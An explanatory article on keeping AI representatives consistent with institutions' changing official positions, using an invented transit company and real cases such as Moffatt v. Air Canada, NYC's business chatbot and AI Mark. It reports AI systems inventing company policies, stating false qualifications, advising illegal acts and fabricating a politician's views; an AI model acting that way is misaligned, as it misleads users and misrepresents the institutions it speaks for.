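# How institutions keep AI representatives consistent with official positions that change

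## What does it mean for an AI system to represent an institution's position?

An AI representative is an AI system that an institution authorizes to answer outsiders on its behalf. The institution can be a company, a ministry, a political party or one politician's office. Public bodies had such systems well before the current generation of AI. By 2022 the US tax service was sending taxpayers to an online "Interactive Tax Assistant", and the immigration service ran a chatbot named Emma. *Automated Legal Guidance at Federal Agencies* (2022) gives both examples. It is a set of recommendations by the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), which advises federal agencies on procedure. Almost a dozen agencies had introduced or piloted such tools in the previous three years.

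The simplest of those tools matched keywords in a question to standard replies. Newer ones use large language models, which are programs trained on very large amounts of text to produce text, and write a new answer to each question. One example is the US government's America.gov chatbot, which helps people find federal information. It went live on 29 September 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US government’s new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026).

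An AI system that composes its own answers can respond to questions that nobody foresaw, but the answers go out before anyone at the institution has read them. They also have to change as the institution's positions change.

Calder Bay Transit, an invented example, is a public company that runs buses and ferries. For years it carried bicycles free. On 12 March its board voted to charge $2 per bicycle on the ferries, starting 1 April. Folding bicycles and all bicycles on buses still travel free. The company's website has an AI representative, the Help Desk, which answers riders' questions day and night.

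### Speaking for an institution and speaking about it

If a general chatbot such as ChatGPT wrongly tells a rider that bicycles travel free on the Calder Bay ferries, it has made a mistake about Calder Bay. If the Help Desk gives an identical answer, Calder Bay has misinformed a customer about its fares, even if both systems run on the same model, because Calder Bay put the Help Desk there to speak for it and riders know that.

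In *Proxy Assertion*, the philosopher Kirk Ludwig analyses how a principal asserts something through a human spokesperson, or proxy. The principal must have authorized the proxy to speak on its behalf, and the audience must understand the arrangement and know who the proxy is. Ludwig's proxy is an agent who exercises judgement in that role, a description that fits software awkwardly.

In *AI assertion*, Butlin and Viebahn (2025) argue that language models do not themselves assert anything. On their view, an asserter must produce outputs whose function is to describe, and the agents it deals with must be able to sanction it. Models that developers have trained further for correctness may meet the first condition, but nobody can sanction them. People can still use such a system to generate proxy assertions. That seems to be enough for the Help Desk, because Calder Bay makes an assertion when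 it lets the software answer in its name, whether or not the software asserts anything itself.

Institutions do not always accept this. US agencies generally hold that users cannot rely on automated guidance, as ACUS noted. ACUS asked any agency that reserves the right to depart from its tool's answers to say so prominently, including in the written record the user takes away. Such a notice may affect what the user can hold the agency to, which is partly a question of law, but the tool's answers are still given in the agency's name. ACUS also recognized that users might rely on the answers anyway, because they type in their own circumstances and may assume that the reply has taken all of them into account.

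How much of an answer can be attributed to an institution depends on how its representative speaks. Ludwig distinguishes a spokesperson who repeats a prepared message from one who explains the principal's views in their own words. In 2017, for example, Barack Obama's spokesperson Kevin Lewis repeated a prepared message denying that Obama had ever ordered surveillance of a US citizen. When a spokesperson speaks freely, people attribute only the gist to the principal. The principal can disavow details more specific than it meant to convey, and anything beyond the authority it gave.

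An AI representative that composes its answers is nearly always speaking freely in this sense. The Help Desk may write "$2" or "two dollars", or add that the deck gets windy, because Calder Bay's position is only the price. The same reasoning limits what an institution can object to when its position is vague. If Calder Bay had never decided what counts as a folding bicycle, it would have little ground for calling the Help Desk's answer on that point wrong.

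### The parts of an official position

An official position is a statement of policy, rule or view that someone with the authority to do so has adopted for the institution, for a given scope and period. Calder Bay's wording is "a bicycle costs $2 on the ferries", and a loose paraphrase such as "Calder Bay charges for bicycles" omits the ferries. The board adopted the $2 charge. The position's scope is non-folding bicycles on the ferries, and its validity period (the dates between which it applies) runs from 1 April until the board decides otherwise.

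The validity period is easy to confuse with the date on the document. The minutes are dated 12 March, but a rider who asks on 20 March what a bicycle costs that day should still be told that it travels free. A system that always used the newest document would give the wrong answer for almost three weeks.

It matters who adopted a position, because the position need not match what anyone inside the institution thinks. Ludwig gives the example of a chess club that votes separately on whether a proposed meeting has a central location, a convenient time and adequate facilities. A different third of the members rejects each condition, so each one passes by two to one. The club then sincerely announces that the meeting satisfies all three, although no member believes it does. That position exists because of the vote, and nobody could recover it by asking members what they think or by averaging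 what they have written.

eCFR's *Advisory opinions* is the online text of the rule under which the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issues written opinions on matters of general applicability. An advisory opinion represents the "formal position of FDA", and the agency must follow it until it amends or revokes it. The FDA must announce a change the same way it announced the original opinion, or in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. It must also keep a chronological index with the date of every opinion. Whenever possible, an amendment states any transition period and when actions people took under the old opinion stop being acceptable. If there is an immediate and significant danger to health, the agency may take enforcement action that contradicts an opinion before changing it, but only with the Commissioner's personal approval.

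### Why some texts outrank others

Calder Bay has only a list of fares, some press releases, frequent statements from its chief executive, and a website that has grown over fifteen years.

The list of fares determines the price because it is the rule the board adopted. The press release, "Bikes to pay $2 from April", came from the communications office, which can report the board's decision but cannot change it, and the release omits folding bicycles. At a public meeting, the chief executive, who does not set fares, said the charge would "probably be gone by summer", which was a forecast or perhaps a wish. A page from 2019, "Cycling with us", is still up and lists bicycle travel as free, which was correct when it was written. A language model receives all four as text about bicycles at Calder Bay, and the old page may well be the clearest.

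An institution's position is the one adopted by someone with the authority to do so, so no single ranking of sources applies to every institution. In a politician's office, the politician's remark may be the position, because the politician is the one who adopts it. A company may state its view on a public controversy only in a press release.

Under the FDA's rule, what an employee says aloud, or writes outside the set procedures, is that employee's best judgement at the time and does not commit the agency. But the preamble to a regulation, which explains the rule, counts as an advisory opinion. So does trade correspondence that the FDA issued between 1938 and 1946, unless the agency has since repudiated it or a court has overruled it. A letter from 1940 can therefore carry more authority than an email from last week. The government updates the eCFR continuously, but the official legal edition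 is the printed one.

### Five ways to fail

An answer contradicts the official position if the two cannot both be true. The position that applies is the one in force at the time the question is about, which may be in the past or future. For example, a rider who asks in May what a bicycle cost in February should be told that it was free.

The Help Desk can fail in at least five ways, and not all of them are contradictions. Suppose that it is May:

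1. It contradicts the current position: "Folding bicycles cost $2 on the ferries."
2. It repeats a superseded position, one that was valid until a later one replaced it: "Bicycles travel free on all our services."
3. It invents a position where none exists: "We refund the bicycle charge if your ferry is over 20 minutes late."
4. It gives different users different answers: Ana learns that her bicycle costs $2, and Ben, with the same question, that his travels free.
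5. It reveals a position before the institution has announced it: "The charge goes up to $3 in September."

Repeating a superseded position usually also contradicts the current one, but it should be listed separately because it is harder to catch. The answer was once correct, and anyone who checks the 2019 page will find the same answer there.

An invented refund, by contrast, contradicts no official position, because the board has never decided anything about refunds. A test that only compared answers with official positions would not detect it. The September price may be accurate, but disclosing it was wrong because the board had not yet chosen to make it public.

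An AI system that represents an institution fails when it gives different users different answers, even if no single answer is wrong. America.gov did this within a day of its launch. In *Ask Trump's AI chatbot who won in 2020*, the Axios reporter Avery Lotz (2026) describes asking the chatbot at about 9:15 a.m. who won the 2020 presidential election. It refused to answer, replying that the service does not provide "political commentary". An editor in New Jersey also received refusals, but a colleague in Arkansas was told that Joe Biden had won. By the time the article appeared, Lotz was getting answers again.

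A refusal of this kind is called an abstention. The system declines to answer or refers the question to a person. Abstaining does not contradict any position, and it is often the right response when the institution has none. But a member of the public who compared responses with a friend that morning could not have said what the government's position was, or whether it had one.

### Consistency and truth

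Much of what an institution tells the public is true because the institution decided it. If its board votes to set a price at $2, the price is $2, so an AI representative that states the official position also states the truth. When the position concerns something the institution does not control, the representative can state it accurately and still be wrong.

Suppose Calder Bay's official view is that the charge has not put cyclists off, but its own counts show a fifth fewer of them on the ferries since April, and surveys of riders point to the charge as the reason. The Help Desk can repeat the official view, which is false, or contradict it by giving riders the counts and survey results. It could also write "Calder Bay's position is that the charge has not put cyclists off", which reports the position accurately, but many riders will take it as a claim about cyclists. Using a knowledge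 base, the collection of documents such a system draws its answers from, does not remove the problem, because the documents may contain the false view.

America.gov shows how hard it can be to identify an institution's official position. Lotz and other reporters found that on its first day the service gave answers that contradicted President Trump on the 2020 election, the attack on the Capitol of 6 January 2021 and Barack Obama's birthplace. The answers were true, but it is harder to say whether they contradicted an official position. The president's claims about 2020 are a leader's remarks, while the count of 306 electoral votes to 232 is in the federal record. One could describe the same answer as departing from the principal's view or as keeping to the official record. Choosing between these descriptions requires knowing who may adopt a position for the government on such a question,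 and the public could not see the service's instructions.

### Where an answer comes from

A language model that serves as a representative draws on three sources. The first is trained-in knowledge, which is what it can produce from its training alone. If the training text included the page "Cycling with us", free bicycles are part of that knowledge, and the board's vote doesn't change that. The second is the system prompt, the standing instructions that the operator gives before any user speaks, such as "You answer for Calder Bay Transit. Do not discuss pay negotiations." The third is the documents the operator supplies, such as the list of fares. Operators often use software to search these for relevant passages when a question arrives. Making the model answer from supplied documents, instead of from its training alone, is called grounding.

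These sources can conflict. Training may lead the system to answer that bicycles are free, while the list of fares gives $2 and the system prompt does not mention bicycles. The operator wants the system to follow the list, but supplying the list does not guarantee that it will.

Chance also affects a system's answers. A model typically picks each next word from a range of likely ones, so the same question can produce different wording on different runs. This is mostly harmless because the gist stays the same, but the substance can change when a question falls near the edge of what the system is supposed to answer. David Nesting, a former deputy chief information officer at the US government's personnel office, told Lotz that this might explain the mixed replies from America.gov. He also suggested that the service's two models, Google's Gemini and Elon Musk's Grok, may treat a question differently,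 and that the service may reuse a stored answer for up to two hours. Lotz's colleague in Florida found that rephrasing a question could change the response. Outsiders could not tell which of these caused the mixed replies without knowing how the government had configured the service.

*What ‘AI Mark’ taught me about the realities of the new technology* describes how the British member of parliament Mark Sewards worked with a local company to build a talking version of himself for constituents who called when his office was closed. They started from a general model, GPT-4o mini, and gave it his stances, speeches and usual answers to casework questions. They then set guardrails, which are rules or filters that limit what the system may answer.

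With loose guardrails, AI Mark could hold useful conversations, but it might also write dating profiles on demand. PoliticsHome, a political news site, got it to write a haiku about Nigel Farage. After thousands of conversations, Sewards tightened the guardrails until AI Mark responded only to key phrases, which made it hard to distinguish from an old-fashioned chatbot. He also read every transcript to avoid missing constituents' questions, and found that the system had saved him no time.

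## What follows when an AI representative states a position the institution does not hold?

Sewards could tighten AI Mark's guardrails after a bad answer, but by then a user may already have acted on it. On 11 November 2022, the day Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked its chatbot about bereavement fares, which are reduced fares for people travelling because of a death in the family. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could still claim the lower fare by submitting a refund form within 90 days of the ticket's issue date. Air Canada's policy did not allow claims made after travel.

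### Moffatt v. Air Canada

According to the Civil Resolution Tribunal's decision in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the words "bereavement fares" in the chatbot's answer linked to a page titled "Bereavement travel", which contradicted the chatbot by ruling out requests made after the trip. Moffatt relied on the chatbot's answer, bought a ticket out and another back, and applied for the reduced rate on 17 November. The following February, an Air Canada representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", pointed to the link, and said the company had noted the issue so that it could update the chatbot. Moffatt still got no refund and took the airline to the tribunal.

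Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but did not explain why. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. The phrase "separate legal entity" is Rivers's paraphrase, though retellings often attribute it to the airline. He called the argument "a remarkable submission" and replied that the chatbot was simply part of Air Canada's website.

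The claim succeeded as negligent misrepresentation. This requires a customer to show that the company owed them a duty of care and negligently told them something untrue or misleading, and that they reasonably relied on the statement and lost something as a result. The duty arose from the commercial relationship, and Rivers found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. The airline's best point was that the correct policy was available through the link, but it could not explain why the page deserved more trust than the chatbot, or why customers should check one part of its website against another.

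Moffatt had paid C$1,630.36 for flights that would have cost C$979.48 at the bereavement rate. The tribunal awarded the difference of C$650.88, plus C$36.14 in interest and C$125 in fees, a total of C$812.02.

Air Canada had to compensate one customer who believed its chatbot's answer. The answer did not become the airline's policy, so Air Canada could go on refusing late requests from everyone else.

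The decision is a weak precedent. The tribunal resolves small disputes in British Columbia, and its rulings do not bind any court. Steve Hedley, writing to a law discussion list the week after (Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*), called it a low-level decision with only a superficial analysis of the problem. The evidence was also limited. Air Canada sent an employee to represent it and relied on contract terms that it did not submit, so the tribunal did not test a properly argued contractual defence. Air Canada also did not say what kind of chatbot it used. The conversation took place about three weeks before ChatGPT's release, and the answer may have come from an older, scripted chatbot.

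### Court rulings and new rules since then

The Higher Regional Court of Hamm in Germany, a more senior court, reached a similar result on 12 May 2026. The consumer association Verbraucherzentrale NRW brought the case and has published the judgment. The defendant, Aesthetify, sells cosmetic treatments, and its two managing directors are doctors known publicly as "Dr. Rick" and "Dr. Nick". In April 2025 its chatbot told a questioner that both were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. In answer to two further questions, it gave them two more specialist titles, neither of which exists. Neither director had completed any specialist training.

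Aesthetify argued that the chatbot worked autonomously and that a contractor had built it using only the company's own web pages and frequently asked questions. Both sides agreed that this material contained no false claims about the directors, but the association did not concede Aesthetify's account of how the chatbot worked. If that account is right, the chatbot produced a false statement from accurate material. The website had at some point advertised other doctors at the company who did hold specialist titles, so the chatbot may have attributed their qualifications to the directors, although the court made no finding on this.

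The court treated the answers as the company's own conduct. After the complaint, Aesthetify had easily added an instruction to answer questions about qualifications neutrally and a filter that suppressed the German word for a specialist, "Facharzt". The judges concluded from this that the company controlled the system, even if nobody could explain how it arrived at a particular answer. They added that the company should have expected prospective patients to ask about qualifications and dealt with the question before launch. They left open whether a company is also responsible for false statements that a user provokes with leading questions.

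German law lets a consumer association sue over misleading commercial statements, so no deceived patient had to come forward. Aesthetify faces a fine of up to €250,000 each time it culpably repeats the violation. The ruling was not yet final in June 2026, according to CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V.v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026), and the court has allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice.

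A Munich court went further in June 2026 and attributed the contents of AI Overviews, Google's search summaries, to Google itself. ASIS International reported that the court also issued a temporary injunction against false claims in the summaries. Google will challenge the judgment and maintains that the case concerns isolated errors, according to TechCentral's *Google on the hook for what its AI tells users, court rules* (2026). The summaries are not statements of Google's own policy, so the case is relevant here mainly for the court's view of Google's disclaimer.

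The Hangzhou Internet Court in China decided the other way. A user named Liang had asked a general AI tool about a university, and it described a campus that does not exist. When Liang showed it evidence of the error, the tool promised compensation if it was wrong and suggested he sue for it, which he did. Sixth Tone reported that the court held that an AI system cannot make legally binding statements of intent, and that the developer had not authorized this one to make them for it. The law firm Gowling WLG dates the judgment to January 2026 and says it is final because neither side appealed.

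The Hangzhou ruling is hard to apply to a company's own help desk. Liang's tool was not meant to answer questions about its developer's payments, whereas Air Canada put its chatbot on its website to answer questions about Air Canada. But the court's view that AI cannot act as a representative at all, as Gowling WLG summarizes it, would seem to cover both tools. A Chinese court could still hold a company responsible for its help-desk chatbot's answers by treating them as the company's own statements, much as Rivers did.

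No US court appears to have decided a similar case by June 2026, according to DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026). In California, AB 316, enacted in 2025, bars a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously, although the defendant can still dispute causation and foreseeability. DLA Piper reads the Canadian and German cases as a possible sign that courts will in effect hold companies strictly liable for what their chatbots tell customers, even if the companies were careful. That would go beyond Moffatt, in which the tribunal found that the company had been careless.

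In October 2026, New York City proposed a rule that would require companies to disclose automated customer service, offer a human, and avoid repeatedly giving irrelevant or incorrect information (Sundaram, 2026, *NYC proposes crackdown down on AI customer service chatbots*). Customers would not have to prove any loss. Fines would start at $525 and reach $3,500 from the third violation. The city scheduled a public hearing for 19 November.

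### Apparent authority and reasonable reliance

Moffatt recovered a loss, but a customer might instead want the company to keep the promise its chatbot made. Lawyers then look to apparent authority. Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of US law, apparent authority arises when an outsider reasonably believes that someone may act for a principal and that belief can be traced to something the principal did. If a shop puts an assistant behind the till and privately forbids discounts, a customer who gets 10% off can normally keep the discount, because the customer had no way of knowing about the ban.

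Apparent authority is stricter on the principal than the ordinary view of spokespeople. In Ludwig's account, a principal can disavow what a spokesperson says beyond the authority it gave. Under apparent authority, the principal can do so only if the listener knew about the limits of that authority or should have guessed them.

The *Restatement* treats computer programs as tools of the people who use them, so a chatbot is not strictly an agent with authority of any kind. Schneier on Security's *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?* (2026) argues that the law should treat AI agents as agents of whoever deploys them. A court could also set aside agency law and treat the chatbot's words as the company's own offer. Either way, it would have to ask whether the customer's belief was reasonable.

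*The Bot Gave Away the Store* discusses a case in which a shop's chatbot raised a customer's discount to 80% and produced a coupon code. The ordering system rejected the code, so the customer paid a deposit on a large order and put the code in the comments. The owner cancelled the order and refunded the deposit. Suppose the order was worth $1,000. The refund undoes the customer's loss, but enforcing the promise would require the shop to sell the goods for $200. A court might well refuse to enforce it, since few people would expect a shop to sell at such a price, and the code's rejection was a warning.

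Superseded positions are easier to believe than other mistaken ones. A rider who hears from the Help Desk in May that bicycles travel free on the ferries gets no sign that the answer is out of date, but loses only $2. An outdated answer about visas, pensions or cancelled holidays could cost someone thousands.

A misstated position can also harm an institution when nobody has a legal claim. In April 2025 a user of Cursor, a programming tool, asked support why switching machines kept logging them out. The AI support bot, "Sam", answered that the product allowed one device per subscription as a security feature. There was no such policy. Fisher (2025), in *A Contact Center Chatbot Invents Company Policies, Now Customers Want Out*, described how the user posted the answer on Reddit, where others called the rule "asinine" and said they were cancelling, though nobody outside Cursor knows how many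 did. About three hours later a company representative replied that customers could use several machines, and that Cursor was investigating whether a recent security change had caused the logouts. The bot had presented what was probably a software fault as company policy.

### When the institution is a government

New York City launched a chatbot in autumn 2023 to help business owners with city rules. It ran on Microsoft's AI service, and the city promised "trusted information" from more than 2,000 of its web pages (THE CITY, 2024). In 2024 reporters from THE CITY and The Markup found that the chatbot was advising businesses to break the law. According to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026), it told employers they could take a cut of their workers' tips and told shops they could refuse cash, although the city had outlawed refusing cash in 2020. Offenhartz (2024) found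 in *New York City's AI chatbot* that it was still giving false guidance after the first reports, including that an employer could fire a worker for complaining about sexual harassment.

Mayor Eric Adams kept the chatbot running and said the city would fix the problems. The city improved some answers and seems to have narrowed the range of questions the chatbot would take. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* (December 2025) describes auditors asking about business trash disposal and getting a refusal, then repeating the question and getting a detailed answer. Even writing "nyc" instead of "NYC" could change the response. The city's technology office claimed over 95% accuracy, but when the auditors recalculated the August 2025 figures using all the questions users had asked, they got between 84.8% and 92.7%. Adams's successor,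 Zohran Mamdani, called the chatbot "functionally unusable", and the city had taken it down by 4 February 2026.

An employer who had taken workers' tips on the chatbot's advice would still have broken the law, and would probably have had little recourse against the city. US courts rarely hold a government to an official's mistaken statement. In *Federal Crop Insurance Corp. v. Merrill* (1947), Idaho farmers told a federal insurer's local agent that they had reseeded most of their wheat on land where an earlier crop had failed. The agent assured them that the insurance covered it, but a regulation excluded reseeded wheat, and the insurer refused to pay after a drought. The Supreme Court sided with the insurer 5–4, though it assumed that a private company would have had to pay. The majority reasoned that anyone who deals with the government takes the risk that an official has exceeded their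 authority, and that the regulation bound the farmers whether or not they had read it.

*Office of Personnel Management v. Richmond* (1990) concerned advice based on a superseded rule. Charles Richmond, a retired Navy welder with a disability pension, asked Navy staff how much he could earn without losing it. They told him the rule that applied before Congress changed it in 1982 and gave him an out-of-date leaflet. Richmond took extra work driving a school bus, earned too much under the new rule, and lost six months of pension, a little under $4,000. The Supreme Court held that mistaken advice could not entitle him to the money, because the Constitution allows payments from the Treasury only as Congress has authorized. The Court left open whether a government's mistake could bind it in other kinds of cases. An agency can also choose to bind itself, as the FDA does with its advisory opinions.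 Without such a rule, a user who relies on outdated advice from a federal service such as America.gov is in roughly Richmond's position.

Some official guidance departs from the law on purpose. The law professors Joshua Blank and Leigh Osofsky studied tools such as the tax service's Interactive Tax Assistant in *Automated Legal Guidance* (2020), and their later research informed the ACUS recommendations. They use the word "simplexity" for presenting complicated law as if it were simple, without changing the law. Leaflets do this too, but Blank and Osofsky argue that automated tools do it more, because their answers seem personal, come quickly and leave out the qualifications. A taxpayer who follows a wrong answer still owes the correct tax, and one who is wrongly told that a deduction is unavailable may never find out. People who can afford an adviser hear about the exceptions, so simplification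 mostly harms those who cannot.

Agencies still have good reason to simplify. Most people cannot use a full statement of tax law, and many would get no answer without a simplified one. Human staff on a telephone line simplify too. If every simplification bound the government, agencies would probably publish less and hedge more, which was one of the majority's worries in Richmond. But these reasons only justify leaving out exceptions that few people need. They do not excuse the New York chatbot, which told employers the opposite of the law on tips. They also leave open who should pay when a simplified answer misleads someone. An agency could, for example, waive penalties for people who followed its tool but still collect the tax they owe.

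### Whether a disclaimer solves the problem

A disclaimer is the easiest response, and some courts give it weight. The lawyers Song and Wang explain that the provider in the Hangzhou case met its duty of care partly by reminding users that the output might be inaccurate. Davis (2025), in *Your chatbot, your responsibility?*, suggests that Air Canada might have shifted the job of checking to Moffatt if it had made the chatbot's limits clear. That is possible, since the decision mentions no such warning. But Rivers saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of an airline's website against another, and a disclaimer in small print might not have changed that view.

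The German courts were less receptive. The Munich court found that Google's advice to verify the summaries was not enough. In Hamm, Aesthetify argued that everyone knows chatbots make mistakes. The judges answered that many consumers trust a computer's answer more than a person's because they think machines make fewer mistakes. They added that the company would hardly have installed a chatbot if it expected customers to distrust it.

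Almost any AI representative is meant to give people answers without their having to search through documents, and a notice asking them to check every answer against the documents takes that benefit away. New York offered "trusted information" and later told users to "always double-check" it. Woolworths, the Australian supermarket chain, promoted its assistant Olive as trusted while warning users that it may make mistakes, and the University of Sydney's *Woolworths' AI agent rambled about its 'mother'* (2026) observes that the two messages are hard to reconcile. For a government agency, the disclaimer may add little to the legal protection that Merrill and Richmond already provide.

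A warning does not correct a wrong answer. New York's chatbot carried one when it told employers they could break the law, and a warning would not have stopped Cursor's customers from believing in the one-device rule. A more specific notice might do better. A rider who read "Ferry fares changed on 1 April, and the list of fares is final", with a link, would learn what may be out of date and where to look. The Help Desk could presumably have checked the list itself before answering.

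## How do institutions keep human spokespeople on message, and does it work for AI?

A press officer at Calder Bay who was unsure about a fare would check the list or ask someone before answering. Institutions have long trained staff to do this as part of message discipline, the public-relations practice of keeping everyone who speaks for an institution to agreed messages. Most of the work happens before any journalist calls. The British government has published enough of its guidance to show how this works.

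### How message discipline works

Before an announcement, a British press office writes a press notice, a core script and a pack of agreed answers to the questions journalists will probably ask, according to the Government Communication Service's *Modern Media Operations Guide*. Once the department has settled the press notice, its other communications teams work from the same text so that the website and social media posts match it. For a crisis, the office prepares a holding statement, a short text it can issue while it is still finding out what happened.

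Calder Bay's pack for the bicycle charge might include a dozen questions, such as whether a child's bicycle counts and whether the buses will charge next. The agreed reply to the second could be "Bicycles travel free on the buses, and the board has made no decision to change that", which is accurate and gives a reporter no basis for saying that a bus charge is coming.

British officials call the agreed reply on a subject a "line to take". An undated memo by Gregson, of a government Parliamentary Relations Unit, describes the routine for days when the Prime Minister answered questions in Parliament. The Prime Minister's office asked for briefing between 9 and 10 a.m., departments had to send theirs by 11.30, and the final pack was due at noon. After 12.30 the office accepted a revision only if it materially affected the line to take, not if it only improved the syntax.

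Departments also restrict who may speak. In Stanley's *Working with the Media*, officials may talk to journalists only if they have training, experience and the press office's trust, and only if the subject is neither new nor contentious. A press officer usually sits in, and if nobody does, the official must report afterwards what they said. The US State Department's *Foreign Affairs Manual* (1999) required employees to get clearance even for unofficial speaking and writing covered by its rules.

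Press officers speak on the record as departmental spokespeople wherever possible. Under the Government Communication Service's guidance on propriety, they must always reflect the minister's line clearly and may make "as positive a case as the facts warrant", but they may not mislead. They may not discuss a policy before the government announces it, and the government must tell Parliament first. They pass party-political questions to the party's press office or to a special adviser, a minister's political appointee.

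A press officer who doesn't know whether something is proper asks the department's director of communications, who can ask its most senior official. Margaret Thatcher described a similar chain to Parliament, in which civil servants followed the advice of their chief information officer, who consulted ministers when necessary (Hansard, 1988). Referring a question upward is called escalation, and it gives a spokesperson who has no official answer an alternative to making one up.

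### From a decision to the press desk

In April 1994 Hutu extremists in Rwanda began killing the country's Tutsi minority. For weeks US State Department officials avoided the word "genocide", partly because some feared that using it would oblige the government to act. The line changed on 21 May, when Secretary of State Warren Christopher authorized officials to say that "acts of genocide have occurred", according to an archive's summary of a memo by Moose (1994), *Has Genocide Occurred in Rwanda?*. Christopher also let US delegations agree to resolutions that used the term in various ways.

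At a press briefing that year, Alan Elsner of Reuters tested the new formula by asking, "How many acts of genocide does it take to make genocide?" The department's spokesperson, Christine Shelley, replied that she was not in a position to answer, as Democracy Now! recounts. On 10 June Christopher publicly called the killings genocide.

Shelley did her job by the standards of message discipline. Elsner's question went beyond her department's approved wording, and she declined to invent a position. The exchange still became notorious because it exposed a distinction that the department could not explain. The problem was the department's official line, so a better-trained spokesperson would not have helped much.

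An agreed line can also do harm for far longer than a few weeks. The Infected Blood Inquiry's *The Report* (2024), on how Britain's health service came to infect patients through blood and blood products, has a chapter called "Lines to Take". Planet Radio's *Catalogue of failures, calamity, cover-up* lists the government's repeated use of "inaccurate, misleading and defensive lines to take" among the report's findings. In one of these lines, the government assured people that they had received the best treatment available. Staff who inherit a line like that may see no reason to check it, because someone senior once approved it. An AI representative that repeated approved wording perfectly would also have given the false assurance to anyone who asked.

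### One voice or several

Communication scholars disagree about how much of this discipline an organization should want. In the early 1990s, Don Schultz and other marketing scholars promoted integrated communication, the idea that a company should coordinate its advertising, press work and sales so that it speaks with one voice. They argued that customers deal with the company as a whole, do not care which department wrote what, and trust all the departments less if they contradict each other.

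Lars Thøger Christensen, Joep Cornelissen and colleagues defend letting an organization speak with several voices. They argue that people in different parts of a large organization know different things, and that holding everyone to a central message makes the organization slower to notice when its surroundings change. They also doubt that a single message leads to a single understanding, because audiences interpret messages for themselves. In *The organisation of integrated communications* (2008), Christensen, Fuat Firat and Simon Torp argue for flexible integration, in which the organization agrees on some common rules and lets its units vary within them.

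*Ambiguity as Strategy in Organizational Communication* (Eric Eisenberg, 1984) questioned whether organizations should aim to be clear, arguing that people often use vague language on purpose and with good results. Colleagues with different views can all support a vague goal, and the organization can change what it does without changing what it says. If Calder Bay had promised to make cycling "easy and affordable", it could introduce a $2 charge without taking anything back, whereas a promise to carry bicycles free for ever would have forced it to break its word in public.

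The phrase "acts of genocide" worked similarly, letting the State Department move towards the word "genocide" without admitting that avoiding it had been a mistake. It also shows a weakness in the strategy, which works only if nobody presses the point.

Scholars disagree less than they seem to, because their dispute is mainly about statements of aims, values and forecasts. On these, an organization may have good reasons to let its people differ or to leave a question open. No one argues that spokespeople should give different prices for the same ferry ticket.

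The one-voice view is the simplest for an AI representative to apply. The Help Desk would give everyone the substance of the approved reply, and decline to answer when there was no approved reply.

The case for several voices is harder to apply to AI, because the variety that Christensen and colleagues value comes from people who know different things. A deckhand, for example, may know that the bicycle rack fills up by eight. When a language model tells Ana one price and Ben another, the difference doesn't come from any such knowledge. Calder Bay could still apply part of their argument by having its AI representative adjust its emphasis to the person asking while keeping the price fixed, and by reading the questions riders ask it. Reading those questions would help with the worry that an organization with one voice stops listening.

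Eisenberg's view would require the AI to repeat a vague statement without clarifying it. This may be the hardest requirement of all, because developers train language models to be helpful, and a rider can always ask what "affordable" means or whether $3 would still be affordable. A human spokesperson would repeat the statement, but a model may give a plausible yes and so invent a position. Paraphrasing freely is fairly safe when the position is a price, but when a statement is deliberately vague, its exact wording is most of the position, so the AI should probably quote it.

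### Victoria Shi

Ukraine's foreign ministry applied the one-voice view very strictly. On 1 May 2024 it introduced Victoria Shi, a computer-generated figure that delivered official comments on consular matters by video. People wrote and verified every statement, and AI generated only "the visual part", the ministry's press service said in VOA's *Ukraine unveils AI-generated foreign ministry spokesperson*. Each video carried a QR code linking to the text on the ministry's website, and The Odessa Journal noted that a video without the code was not authentic. The ministry also kept a human spokesperson.

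A week earlier, Ukraine had suspended consular services for men of fighting age living abroad, so that they would have to go home for their paperwork and might face the draft. An improvised sentence about who still qualified for services could have done real damage. Victoria Shi could not improvise, and could contradict the ministry only if the script contained a mistake or had gone out of date.

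It could not take over much of a spokesperson's work either, although the ministry did publish answers to journalists' questions in the figure's name. In one answer, which appears in Ukrainian News Agency's *AI representative of Foreign Ministry reports that she was invented by Kuleba*, the ministry assured the media that real people would stay in contact with them, while Victoria Shi would do routine work such as reading out official statements.

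The ministry has since stopped using Victoria Shi. The avatar delivered 11 comments, the last in October 2024 about a road accident in Poland, according to dev.ua's *During the implementation of the project, it did not receive the expected*. The ministry said that the media had shown less interest than it expected and that it had spent no public money on the project, according to Ukrainian News Agency's *AI did not work*. It did not mention any mistake by the avatar. Journalists could get the same words faster from the linked text and could not ask the video questions, which may be why so few wanted it.

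### AI Mark

Mark Sewards gave his AI representative, AI Mark, far more freedom. He had received more than 6,000 messages in his first three months as an MP, and at the launch in August 2025 he described AI Mark as "a much more useful voicemail service". Its makers, Neural Voice, used his contributions in Parliament, his social media profiles and his earlier letters to constituents, according to West Leeds Dispatch's *MP Mark Sewards launches AI version of himself*. This material showed what Sewards had said on many subjects, but it was not a set of agreed replies to the questions people would ask.

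After testing AI Mark extensively, Sewards sent it to journalists first because he knew they would try to break it. One of them talked to it for an hour on launch day for PoliticsHome's *I Spoke To Britain's First AI MP And It Got A Bit*. It mostly kept to the Labour Party's line, but when the reporter brought up the Iraq war, it replied that Tony Blair's decision to join had "significantly affected Labour's legacy" and had made the party more cautious about military action. Sewards had never spoken publicly about Iraq. He explained that the system was drawing on his policy positions and on other responses he had given it.

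It was a mild opinion that many Labour MPs would share, but it was invented, and a listener had no way to tell it from a real position. A press officer with no line on Iraq would have said that the MP had not commented.

AI Mark made a worse error when a reporter for the newspaper Metro asked it about cuts to Universal Credit, a British welfare benefit. It claimed that Sewards opposed the cuts, although he had voted for them, Raconteur reported. His vote was on the public record, and some of his constituents live on the benefit.

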